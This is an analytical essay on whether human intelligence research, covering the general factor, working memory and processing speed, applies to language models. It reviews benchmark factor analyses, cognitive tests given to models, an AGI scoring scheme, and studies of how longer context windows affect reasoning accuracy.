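Like process overlap theory, the mutualism model explains g without a single underlying ability. Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed it in 2006. In their model, abilities start out separate and strengthen one another as they develop. A child with a good memory follows longer explanations and so learns to reason better. Better reasoning then helps the child organise information, which makes it easier to remember.

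A simplified version with two abilities shows how this produces a correlation. Once a person has finished growing, suppose that

memory = A + 0.3 × reasoning

reasoning = B + 0.3 × memory

A and B are the levels the person would have reached in each ability if neither had helped the other. Assume that A and B vary equally between people and are uncorrelated. Memory and reasoning will still correlate at 2 × 0.3 ÷ (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55. This correlation needs no common cause, and nothing in the person corresponds to general intelligence.

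Mutualism seems the most favourable explanation for a forecaster, because under it more memory does improve reasoning. But the correlation still exaggerates the benefit. Raising someone's memory by one unit raises their reasoning by 0.3 units, while a forecast based on the correlation would be 0.55. The correlation is higher because it also includes the effect of reasoning on memory.

The benefit also takes time, because it comes from learning. When an operator lengthens a finished model's context window or moves it to faster chips, the model's weights stay the same, and it has no later period of learning, as a child does, in which to use the extra memory. Developers could create something like mutualism by training a model on longer documents or by using faster hardware to generate more practice problems. The gain would then depend on how well that training worked, which we can't infer from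 human correlations.

### Do AI models have a general factor?

Researchers can also compare AI models with one another instead of with people. They can treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then check whether models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on the others.

Language models that score well on one test tend to score well on others, and this pattern is stronger than in people. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and knowledge. The average correlation between two tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with usually 40% to 50% in people.

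Later studies used different models and methods and found even larger shares. The figure was nearly 80% for the 77 models in Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), 75% for the 156 models that Haznitrama and colleagues analysed, and 79.4% for the recent leading models in *One Capability or Many?* (2026). The overlap is strong enough to be useful for estimating missing results. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) describes how to predict a model's missing benchmark scores from the ones already available, using a table that is more than three-quarters blank.

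These percentages depend partly on how many tests a study includes. Many of the studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the test scores that captures as much of the variance as possible. If k tests all correlate equally at r, this average explains

(1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

of the variance. Twelve tests that correlate at 0.45 would give 50%, and five would give 56%, although the tests are no more closely related.

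Krakauer found that the general factor explained 90% of the variance among 19 models on only five benchmarks, partly because newer models were better at everything. After removing the effect of release date, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the factor still explained 77% of the variance, so progress over time doesn't fully account for it. The factor may be weakening, since it explained only 64% of the variance among models from late 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length. But that figure comes from just four models, too few to establish a trend.

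*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is both the oldest and the strongest evidence against a single factor. It analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and the basic skill of predicting the next word. Models given extra training to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting ordinary text (−0.50). The sample was small and the statistical model fitted poorly. Still, the result suggests that a change to a model can improve one ability while harming another, even when the two are positively correlated across models in general.

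### What makes one model better than another?

Larger models tend to score higher on the general factor. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between a model's score and its number of parameters. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and much more slowly after that. Burnell and colleagues found that all three of their factors correlated with the logarithm of model size, at 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for predicting text.

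Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the general factor is little more than a proxy for model size. In a standard analysis of 4,395 models, one factor explained 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. When the analysis adjusted for model size and for scores levelling off near the top, two large factors and a smaller third replaced it.

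But size accounted for only about 47% of the variance in the dominant factor. Removing its effect from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so even after accounting for size, models that were good at one task still tended to be good at others. Better data and training methods are likely reasons, but Kearns didn't measure them.

The best evidence about scaling comes from comparing models within a family, meaning models that one developer trained in a similar way at different sizes. This is closer to an experiment than any comparison between people, because the developer deliberately changed the scale and kept much of the rest the same. Ruan and colleagues found that within each family, the general component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute, the total computation used in training. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore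 added roughly the same number of points. So even for compute, the input with the strongest evidence behind it, it would be wrong to forecast gains proportional to the increase.

None of this shows whether context length or speed contributes to the general factor. Burnell and colleagues, Ilić and Gignac, Ruan and colleagues, and Kearns compared their factors with model size, training data or training compute, but not with context length or tokens per second. Ilić and Gignac suggested that a context window might be a rough stand-in for short-term memory, but none of their 12 tests measured memory span or processing speed.

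Haznitrama and colleagues included a benchmark that requires reasoning over long documents. Scores on it correlated at 0.875 with the general factor, near the middle of the range for the ten benchmarks (0.768 to 0.943). Models that reason well about long documents also tend to be good at science and programming. But the benchmark measures how many answers a model gets right, so the same correlation could appear even if every model had a context window of the same size.

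Speed might even correlate negatively with ability across models. Larger models need more computation for each token, so they usually run more slowly than small ones on the same hardware. A forecaster who treated that correlation as causal would make the reverse of Ana's mistake and conclude that slowing a model down makes it smarter.

### Any system that reasons in steps

The best argument for the analogy between people and machines, which doesn't depend on correlations, is that any system that solves a problem in steps has to keep its intermediate results somewhere and combine them correctly. This is true of a person doing long multiplication, whether in their head or on paper, and of a language model writing out a chain of thought. If working memory matters in people because reasoning has this structure, something like it should matter in machines too.

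Kearns's analysis provides some support. The third factor was strongest in multi-step puzzles that require keeping track of a changing situation. In one, a few people repeatedly swap objects, and the solver has to say who ends up with what. This ability was mostly confined to the largest models. It resembles working memory, and Kearns found it in the scores without building a human theory of memory into the analysis. The resemblance is still a matter of interpretation, because the researcher has to decide what the tasks in a factor have in common. Whether a psychological concept means the same thing in a model as in a person is a fundamental concern for the whole field, according to Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Large language model psychometrics*.

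Even if the resemblance is real, the ability has little to do with the size of the context window. The swapping puzzles are short and usually fit in the window even when a model fails, so a longer window would not help. To solve one, a model has to update its record correctly after every swap. Suppose a puzzle has 50 swaps, and one mistake ruins the answer. A model that gets each update right 98% of the time will solve 36% of such puzzles. At 99% it will solve 61%, and at 99.9% it will solve 95%.

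The argument does imply that a context window can be too small. If a problem takes 30,000 tokens of working, a model limited to 8,000 will probably fail unless it can store notes elsewhere, while one with 32,000 has a chance. Going from 32,000 to a million doesn't help with that problem, though it may let the model solve much longer ones. On this view, extra memory helps in jumps, and the size of each jump depends on how many more problems fit in the larger window.

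## How do language models do on memory and speed tests made for people?

Language models repeat what they have read far better than people can, but they lose much of that advantage when they have to rearrange the information, update it or ignore part of it. If a context window did the job of human working memory, models should do well on the tests psychologists use to measure it, and good scores should go with good reasoning, as they do in people.

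### Repeating digits and sorting cards

de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, gave standard memory tests to six open models: a smaller and a larger version each of Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2. A model's answers can change with small differences in wording, so the team used 30 versions of the instructions and averaged the results.

They also tested two other abilities, using the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test and a flanker task with letters. In the card test, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number of symbols, and has to work out the correct rule from being told whether each match was right or wrong. The rule changes several times without warning. In the flanker task, the model had to answer A if the middle letter was X or C, and L if it was B or V. For BBCBB the right answer is A, even though a B in the middle would make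 it L.

| Test | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Reversing 15 digits | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span (sums) | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span (sentences) | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting, basic instructions | 12–32% | 77% |
| Flanker task, misleading letters | 40–60% | 95% |

All six models could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly, but reversing just 15 was much harder, and the smaller Qwen2 never did it correctly. The digits were still in the context window, so losing them can't explain the failures. The models scored well above people on complex span tests. The n-back, which requires constant updating, was the only memory test on which they had no clear advantage.

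The models did worst on card sorting. Each of the three rules pointed to a different card, so choosing a rule at random would have got 33% right. None of the six models did better than that with the basic instructions. A second set of instructions named the three rules and gave a strategy of keeping the same rule after a correct answer and switching after a wrong one. A player who followed that strategy exactly would make about two mistakes each time the rule changed and get nearly 90% of the 102 cards right. With these instructions, the models got 28% to 50%. The strategy requires remembering only the previous turn, so limited memory can't explain the low scores. All six models also became less accurate as the conversation got longer.

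de Langis and colleagues then tried reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. This helped greatly on the flanker task. With misleading letters, a reasoning version of the smaller Llama got 91% right, compared with 47% for the ordinary version. But the models wrote hundreds or thousands of tokens to answer a question that takes a person less than half a second. On card sorting, the best reasoning model reached only 53%, and the models often failed to finish thinking within 30,000 tokens.

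### Is working memory the bottleneck?

de Langis and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck for the intelligence of language models is not working memory. They blame other executive functions, the abilities people use to direct their thoughts and actions, such as ignoring distractions and switching between rules. They argue that the models had longer spans than people but worse control, and that the two showed no human-like correlation.

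The gap between the models' spans and their control is large enough to take seriously. The lack of correlation is much weaker evidence, because with only six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant. In the published scores, reversing 15 digits correlates with card sorting at 0.32 under the basic instructions and 0.74 under the instructions that include the strategy. These results are compatible with either no relationship or a close one.

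It is also unclear what the models were doing wrong. In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), an earlier paper by the same team on the same six models, at least half of each model's card-sorting errors came from sticking to the old rule, which would point to trouble letting go of outdated information. In the 2026 paper, such errors made up at most 10% of answers, and most mistakes fitted neither the old rule nor the new one, which would point to trouble finding a rule in the first place. The earlier paper also suggests that models may struggle with the idea of a centre. In one chain of thought from the 2026 study, a model considered whether "middle" might mean the third letter. If that is the problem, low flanker scores are weak evidence about attention.

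The comparison with people is rough too, because the digits a model has to recall stay in its input, and because the human scores come from earlier studies, some of which used different versions of the tests. The six models were fairly small and are now old, and the team ran the larger ones in a compressed form that can reduce accuracy.

### Models that misunderstood the n-back

The first well-known claim about working memory in a language model came from the n-back test. Gong and colleagues gave it to GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and found that performance dropped sharply between the 1-back and the 3-back. They concluded that the model had a working memory limit of about three items, much like people.

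Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, found a different explanation. They used the same sequences of 24 letters, but asked each model to name the earlier letter it was comparing with the current one. A model that keeps naming the previous letter when told to do the 2-back is actually doing the 1-back.

All eight models named the right letter every time on the 1-back. On the 2-back, the four weakest were right only 9% to 15% of the time, GPT-3.5 51% of the time, and the larger Llama 3.1 99% of the time. The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, did the 1-back throughout when given the 2-back. Even with ten short demonstrations and immediate feedback, it never gave two correct answers in a row. A psychologist would assume that a person who did this had misunderstood the instructions.

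The larger Gemma 2 started out doing the 2-back but drifted into the 1-back about halfway through. To find out why, Hu and Lewis filled in some of its earlier answers themselves. The more 1-back answers the conversation contained, the more likely the model was to continue with the 1-back, so it went on repeating the mistakes preserved in its context window.

The larger Llama's accuracy declined gradually, with no limit near three. On the 10-back, the model still named the right letter 57% of the time, or 72% after seeing worked examples of the easier versions.

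Hu and Lewis looked at the letters because match-or-no-match scores can overstate a model's ability. Only eight of the 24 letters matched, so a model that always answered "different" would get 67%. If the sequences that de Langis and colleagues used had a similar share of matches, four of their six models, which scored 67% to 72% on the 3-back, did little or no better than that.

### Keeping track of changes

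Another way to test updating is to ask for a running total. *WMIP* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on short stories about people gaining, losing and exchanging points. In one, Leo starts with 15 points, receives 2 from Carol, loses 2 and then loses 3, and the model has to work out that he has 12 left. The models had to reply with a single number in no more than 16 tokens, and did not use a reasoning mode.

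The models got 84.9% of one-step sums right, but only 31.7% of stories with three to seven changes. Accuracy fell from 44.4% with three changes to 0.8% with 100. A hundred changes take up roughly 1,000 tokens, a tiny part of a modern context window. The whole story stayed in context, but the models couldn't reliably combine the information in one go.

Hou and colleagues separated storage from updating by also asking about people whose points never changed, so that the model only had to find the starting number. Llama 3.3 70B got 53 of 60 of these questions right, but only 4 of 60 when the points had changed. GPT-5.2 got all 60 of each kind right, so good models can do some updating without writing anything down. But it got only 21 of 140 right on longer stories with 10 to 100 changes.

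Some of the low scores came from the limit on output. Claude Opus 4.5 got only 14 of 60 stories right, but 45 of its answers hit the 16-token limit. When it could write up to 512 tokens, its final answer was right for all 60. Across all 18 models, the higher limit raised the number of correct final answers from 355 to 550 out of 1,080. Asking the models to write out their steps raised it to 950, or 88%, and 12 of the models then got every story right.

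Once a model writes "Leo now has 17", that number is in the context window and the model can use it for the next step. The improvement came from writing such intermediate results into the window, which was already large enough to hold them.

Outdated information can also cause errors. People doing the n-back, for example, give false alarms when an old letter seems to match. In *Unable to Forget* (2025), Wang and Sun test language models for something similar by repeatedly changing an item's value and asking for the latest one. They describe the result as a working memory limit that goes beyond context length. Hou and colleagues found some similar confusion when they asked for a person's points partway through a story. Of 360 answers about the total after the second change, 47 gave the total after the first change and 19 gave the final total.

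### Do newer models do better?

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three tests made for people: card sorting, puzzles like Raven's matrices, and the test in which the player searches boxes for a hidden token. In the box search, people had trouble remembering their moves, whereas models struggled to use a record of them.

When the tests were in text, the best models matched or beat people on all three, including card sorting. The card-sorting score for each rule is five divided by the number of cards the player needs to get five in a row right. Eleven people averaged 0.78, or about 6.4 cards per rule, and several models scored in the same range. The earlier failures on card sorting therefore reflect the limits of the models of the time more than a permanent weakness.

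The models did much worse on tests that used images. On the box test with images, Gemini 3 Pro had a perfect score on the easy version but averaged 0.79 on the hard one, where its scores varied widely between identical runs. On card sorting with images, the weaker models usually found the right rule, then strayed from it or returned to one that feedback had already shown to be wrong. Notes that restated the current rule and the latest feedback seemed to help on the harder version, though the improvement just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

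People, by contrast, did worse on the matrices when letters and symbols replaced the pictures. Nine people got about 44% of these text puzzles right, while people in an earlier study got 81% right with pictures. GPT-5 got 54% of the text puzzles right when it chose from eight answers and 60.5% when it wrote its own. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do worse on the versions of the tests that people found harder. The other eight showed no such tendency or the opposite one.

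Models with higher average scores on the three tests tended to do better on ordinary AI benchmarks, with a correlation of 0.86. This fits the general factor found in larger studies of models. But it doesn't show that better memory caused the higher benchmark scores, because one of the three tests measures reasoning directly and all ten models had the full record of their moves.

The newest models in these studies, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, came out in late 2025. Scores have improved quickly from one generation to the next, so current models may well do better.

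### An AGI score from human tests

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a score for artificial general intelligence (AGI) that compares a system's versatility and proficiency with those of a well-educated adult. The score covers ten abilities, each worth ten points. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 out of 100, and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57. The scores most relevant to memory and speed are below.

| Ability (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
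|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sounds, and most tasks with images or video |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Reaction times, visual search, moving a pointer |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half the points for Raven's matrices, and card sorting |

GPT-5 scored four out of ten for working memory, even though it can take in a whole book, because only two of the ten points are for text. It got both of those. It got neither of the two points for sounds, which cover tasks such as recognising a voice or repeating a sentence with a sigh in the middle. It got one of the four points for images and video, which include answering questions about a film up to three hours long, and one of the two for combining different kinds of material, such as pairing pictures with words.

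GPT-4 also got full marks on the text questions, even though Hendrycks and colleagues describe its context window as small. These questions are so short that a longer window makes no difference. The two points GPT-5 gained in working memory came from handling images and mixed material.

The speed score has a similar limitation. It consists of ten tests worth one point each, and a model earns the point by being at least as fast as an average well-educated adult. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both passed on reading, writing and simple arithmetic. One suggested measure of reading speed is how long a model takes to begin answering after it receives 100,000 tokens, which would take a person several hours to read. A model that already passes a test earns nothing more by becoming ten times faster, so the score doesn't reflect most improvements in inference speed.

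GPT-5 failed the other seven speed tests. Several require a quick response to a picture or a sound, such as naming the colour of an image, and GPT-5 was too slow. Time spent on a chain of thought also counts against the model, so the reasoning that improves its answers can lower its speed score. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the reasoning score rose from zero to seven while the speed score didn't change.

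The comparison shows that reasoning scores can rise a great deal without any change in text working memory or speed as these tests measure them. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differed in many other ways. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that reasoning tests may not predict how well AI does on other mental tests, as they do for people, so they gave all ten abilities the same weight.

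Long-term storage is the ability to learn something new and still know it later. The test items include remembering an address from earlier in the day, a person's name from the day before, or the plot of a film from the previous weekend. Both models scored zero. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, developers often hide this weakness by putting everything the model might need into a very long context, such as all the code for a large program. They call this a "capability contortion", their term for using a strength in one area to cover for a serious weakness in another. This workaround takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work well for tasks that build up information over days or weeks. They suggest that an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience might solve the problem.

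### Does the total hide missing abilities?

Adding up the ten scores lets a model offset a complete lack of one ability with high scores on others. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system could score 90 and still have no long-term storage, and they recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. Two critics have proposed changes to the total itself.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the simple average and replaces it with a family of averages:

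average = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores for the n abilities, and p controls how far a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the ordinary average when p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p = −1. For a model that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another, these three averages are 50, 30 and 18. The final score is the mean across all values of p from −1 to 1. By this measure, GPT-5's score falls from 58 (the total that Fourati used) to 24, and GPT-4's falls from 27 to 7.

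The lower number better reflects the missing ability, but its exact value means little because it depends on an arbitrary choice. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. Making that number 1,000 times larger would double GPT-5's geometric mean. There is also no reason to expect either 24 or 58 to match GPT-5's percentages on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult test of abstract puzzles, because the scales are so different. GPT-5 scored 10% to 18% on that test, and Fourati points out that 24 is the closer of the two.

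Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because a slow system can still learn and reason, whereas one that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds suggests basing the weights mainly on how closely each ability relates to g in people, and also on judgements about which abilities depend on others. In one example, reasoning gets 14%, working memory 12%, long-term storage 7% and speed 6%.

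These weights don't solve the problem. Applied to GPT-5's published scores, they raise its total from 57 to about 64. Three of the extra points come from storage, because a complete lack of it now takes seven points off the total instead of ten. Most of the rest come from lower weights for other abilities on which GPT-5 did poorly, such as speed and retrieving memories. Using the weights also means assuming that an ability closely related to g in people is equally important in a machine, which is in doubt. Reynolds presents the weights as provisional and would revise them after experiments that weaken or strengthen one ability in an AI system and measure the effect on the rest.

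Reynolds's proposal to test models again after a delay is more useful. If a model can use a user's preferences only because they are still in a 200,000-token context, it will lose them once that context is gone. Teaching a model something, closing the session and asking about it the next day would distinguish a long context from lasting memory.

### What a context window supplies

The human tests make it possible to compare a context window with working memory one function at a time.

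| Function | In people | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | Holds a few items, which people easily lose or mix up | The context window holds a large amount of text word for word |
| Updating | Replaces an old value with a new one | The old value stays in the window, and the model has to write down the new one or work it out again |
| Control | Keeps attention on what matters and drops what doesn't | Depends on the model's training and chain of thought |
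| Consolidation | Turns some experiences into lasting memories | Leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the information is gone when the session ends unless something saves it elsewhere |

Context windows store information very well, but the models never ran out of room on these tests. They failed at reversing 15 digits and at following a few changes in someone's points while their context windows were nearly empty. Extra storage helps people on problems where they would otherwise run out of room, so even if storage limits human reasoning, a context window may not give models the same advantage.

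The comparison looks even less favourable under Randall Engle's later theory, in which memory tests mainly measure keeping information and reasoning tests mainly measure disregarding it when it is no longer useful. A context window keeps almost everything, including wrong guesses, old values and rules that no longer apply. A model can learn to disregard these, and the best models of late 2025 did so well enough to match people at sorting cards described in text. That ability comes from training and from how the model uses its chain of thought, not from a larger window.

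The context window helps with updating only indirectly, by giving the model room to write out its steps. For the points stories, 512 tokens were enough.

A longer context window can postpone the need for consolidation, because more of a project fits into one session. An assistant with a large enough window could hold a month of conversations. It would still have to reread them to use what they contain, whereas a person who had worked on the project for a month would have become better at it.

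## Do longer context windows make models reason better?

A longer context window lets a model work on problems that would not fit in a shorter one, but there is little evidence that it improves reasoning on problems that already fit. Developers can enlarge a window without making the model better at finding and using the relevant text in it.

### How a model uses its context

Language models use a mechanism called attention to work out which earlier tokens matter for the next one. Each token in the context has a key, a list of numbers describing what it contains, and a value, a list of numbers carrying the information itself. To produce a new token, the model forms a query, which describes what it is looking for, and compares it with every key. Close matches get high scores, and the model turns the scores into weights:

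weight of token i = e^(sᵢ) ÷ (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n tokens in the context. The weights add up to one, and the model uses them to take a weighted average of the values.

Irrelevant tokens can therefore draw weight away from relevant ones. Suppose one token holds the information the model needs and scores 10, while all the others score 0. The relevant token gets 96% of the weight among 1,000 others, 18% among 100,000, and only 2% among a million. Similar-looking text draws away much more weight per token. A single distractor with a score of 9 takes as much weight as about 8,100 tokens scoring 0, and would cut the relevant token's share among 1,000 others from 96% to 71%.

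Real models are less fragile than this. They calculate many separate sets of attention weights, and training can teach them to score relevant tokens higher. The relevant token only needs its score to rise from 10 to 14.6 to keep its 96% share in a context 100 times as long.

But a model has to learn to do that, and few training documents run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it gets little practice at connecting passages that far apart. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, connect this kind of training bias with the loss of accuracy on long inputs. They also cite an older finding that models use information in the middle of a long text less reliably than information at either end. Position can matter in short inputs too. *The Position Curse* (2026) describes models' trouble locating the last few items in a list.

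Long contexts also take a lot of computation and memory. Understanding AI's *Why large language models struggle with long contexts* estimates that a model the size of GPT-3 makes about 415,000 comparisons for a 10-token prompt and 460 billion for a 10,000-token one. A prompt 1,000 times as long therefore needs more than a million times as many comparisons. The keys and values also take up memory on the chips. AI21, an AI company, estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B needs 80 gigabytes for 256,000 tokens, or about 0.3 megabytes per token.

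Newer designs reduce the computation needed for long texts. According to *CypherTurn* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek uses a sparse form of attention that compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, so computation rises nearly in proportion to the length of the text.

### How much of the window works?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the longest context windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. For top models, effective context length, measured at 80% accuracy, rose more than 250-fold in nine months.

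Epoch estimated this usable length from two tests. In one, models answer questions about long stories. In the other, they retrieve a particular passage from a long conversation that also contains a similar passage. For each model and test, Epoch fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of input length and found the length at which the line crossed 80%. It then averaged the lengths from the two tests, estimating the missing length for models that had taken only one test.

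| Model | Released | Window (tokens) | 80% accuracy up to | Share of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2,000,000 | 6,900 | 0.3% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 | 10% |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10,000,000 | 460 | 0.005% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 1,000,000 | 2,400 | 0.2% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1,000,000 | 877,000 | 88% |

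Llama 4 Scout accepts about 100 novels' worth of text, but by this measure it could reliably use only about a page. OpenAI's o3 could use about 270 times as much text as Scout, with a window one-fiftieth the size. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had half the window of Gemini 1.5 Pro but 128 times the usable length.

The individual figures are rough. The story test stops at 192,000 tokens, so the 877,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro is partly an extrapolation. Two earlier releases of the same model, both with 25 March in their names, had estimates of about 123,000 and 14,000 tokens. A model's effective context length also depends heavily on the task. In a harder version of the conversation test, with seven similar passages instead of one, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

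A model's usable length can also change while its window stays the same. Epoch lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 2,300 tokens, and at about 11,200 in a setting labelled "8k", which apparently let the model think for up to 8,000 tokens before answering. Gemini 2.5 Flash's usable length rose from about 18,000 tokens to about 142,000 in a setting with the same label.

### The same problem with more text around it

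These models differ in many ways besides their windows. A cleaner test gives one model the same problem twice, once alone and once with extra text. If the extra text is irrelevant, the best possible result is no change, so the test can show the harm from a longer input but not the benefit of more useful information.

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how well 18 models handle longer inputs. In one task, the model had to find a sentence about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate. All the models became less reliable as the surrounding text grew, and they declined faster when the question and the sentence had less in common. Adding one distractor, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, made the models worse, and four made them worse still.

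Some of the results don't fit a simple account of attention. The position of the sentence made no notable difference, even though earlier work had found that models did worse when the relevant information was in the middle of the input. Models also did better when the surrounding sentences were in random order than when they formed coherent essays. Chroma does not explain the mechanism.

In a more realistic test, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations with an assistant. They saw either the whole history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the 300 tokens. Letting models think first helped with both versions but didn't close the gap. Part of the gap for Claude models came from declining to answer when they were unsure. Chroma stands to benefit from this result because it works on retrieval, finding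 the relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. It has published the code so that others can check the result.

The models in Chroma's tests may have failed to find the right passage. Du and colleagues tried to rule this out by checking whether models could repeat the relevant text word for word. When unrelated essays lengthened the input to 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems exactly, but its accuracy in answering them dropped by 24%.

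They then replaced the essays with blank spaces, and finally hid the extra tokens from the attention mechanism. Hidden tokens can't take attention away from the facts, so the only difference was the distance between the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell. When Llama had to add three numbers from a list of 50, it was right 97% of the time with no extra tokens and 47% of the time with 30,000 hidden ones. On maths word problems, its accuracy fell from 86% to 67%. This is good evidence that, at least in small models, distance alone can reduce accuracy.

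Larger commercial models were less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on the word problems and none on the addition task, while Gemini 2.0 gained six points on the word problems. One version of Claude's score on the multiple-choice questions fell 68 points to 15%. Guessing would have scored about 25%, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

A simple remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant facts and then solve the problem with only that copy in its context. When the original input included about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on the word problems from 36% to 67%.

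### Do newer models have the same problem?

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) tested newer models, all of which generate reasoning before they answer. It gave them 400 olympiad-level maths problems, either alone or after 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, which the prompt labelled as old data.

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Change in length of reasoning |
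|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8% | 80.3% | −14% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8% | 70.8% | −21% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | −43% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8% | 64.0% | −51% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | −32% |

Gemini's small drop on the maths could be chance, while the other four models lost between 4 and 10 points. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini scored 89.6% both with and without the Shakespeare plays. Rodionov and colleagues retested two models with mathematical lemmas instead of Shakespeare and found little difference.

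The models didn't seem to confuse the plays with the problem, but they checked their work less. In an older Qwen model, the first candidate answer came only 12% sooner with the extra text, but the reasoning after it shrank by 36%. Rodionov and colleagues also took nearly finished chains of thought and had the model continue them with different amounts of extra text in front. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with no extra text and 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of it. Since the reasoning up to that point was identical, the extra text must have caused the difference.

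Less checking probably doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model to keep reasoning at its usual length despite irrelevant text. The training worked, but the model's accuracy on an easier set of maths problems still fell from 96.1% to 93.8%.

Even a context of a few thousand tokens can make models reason less accurately. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) compared logic problems in short and long contexts. On the simplest problems, accuracy was 99% with a typical context of 133 tokens and 86% with one of about 2,600. When the test varied context length and proof depth independently, longer contexts and deeper proofs reduced accuracy by comparable amounts.

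The best evidence on the other side comes from *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, a 2026 paper that tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on abstract puzzles in prompts padded with other puzzles. When the prompt grew from 99,000 to 791,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's fell from 28.2% to 24.6%, but neither drop was statistically significant. Leading models may therefore have become much better at ignoring irrelevant text. But the shorter prompt was already very long, so the comparison can't show how much the first 99,000 tokens lowered accuracy.

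Models also tend to struggle more with long inputs when the task is hard. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and other leading models on several tasks with 128,000 tokens of text. Many did well on the easier versions, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks became harder at the same length. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) found that in 64,000-token maths problems, models were less accurate when they copied more of the input into their reasoning. Copying may cause mistakes, or models may copy more when they are stuck.

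### Has reasoning improved as windows have grown?

Epoch's data on usable length end in June 2025, and the largest windows have hardly grown since. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had a window of about a million tokens in April 2025. OpenAI's page for a much later model, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Anthropic has caught up, going from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to a million for Claude Opus 4.6, according to a timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). The largest 2026 window in that timeline is 2 million tokens, for xAI's Grok 4.20, a fifth of what Llama 4 Scout accepted a year earlier.

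GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, had a context window of 1.05 million tokens. If OpenAI's context window had grown 30-fold a year, it would have reached about 30 million tokens by then.

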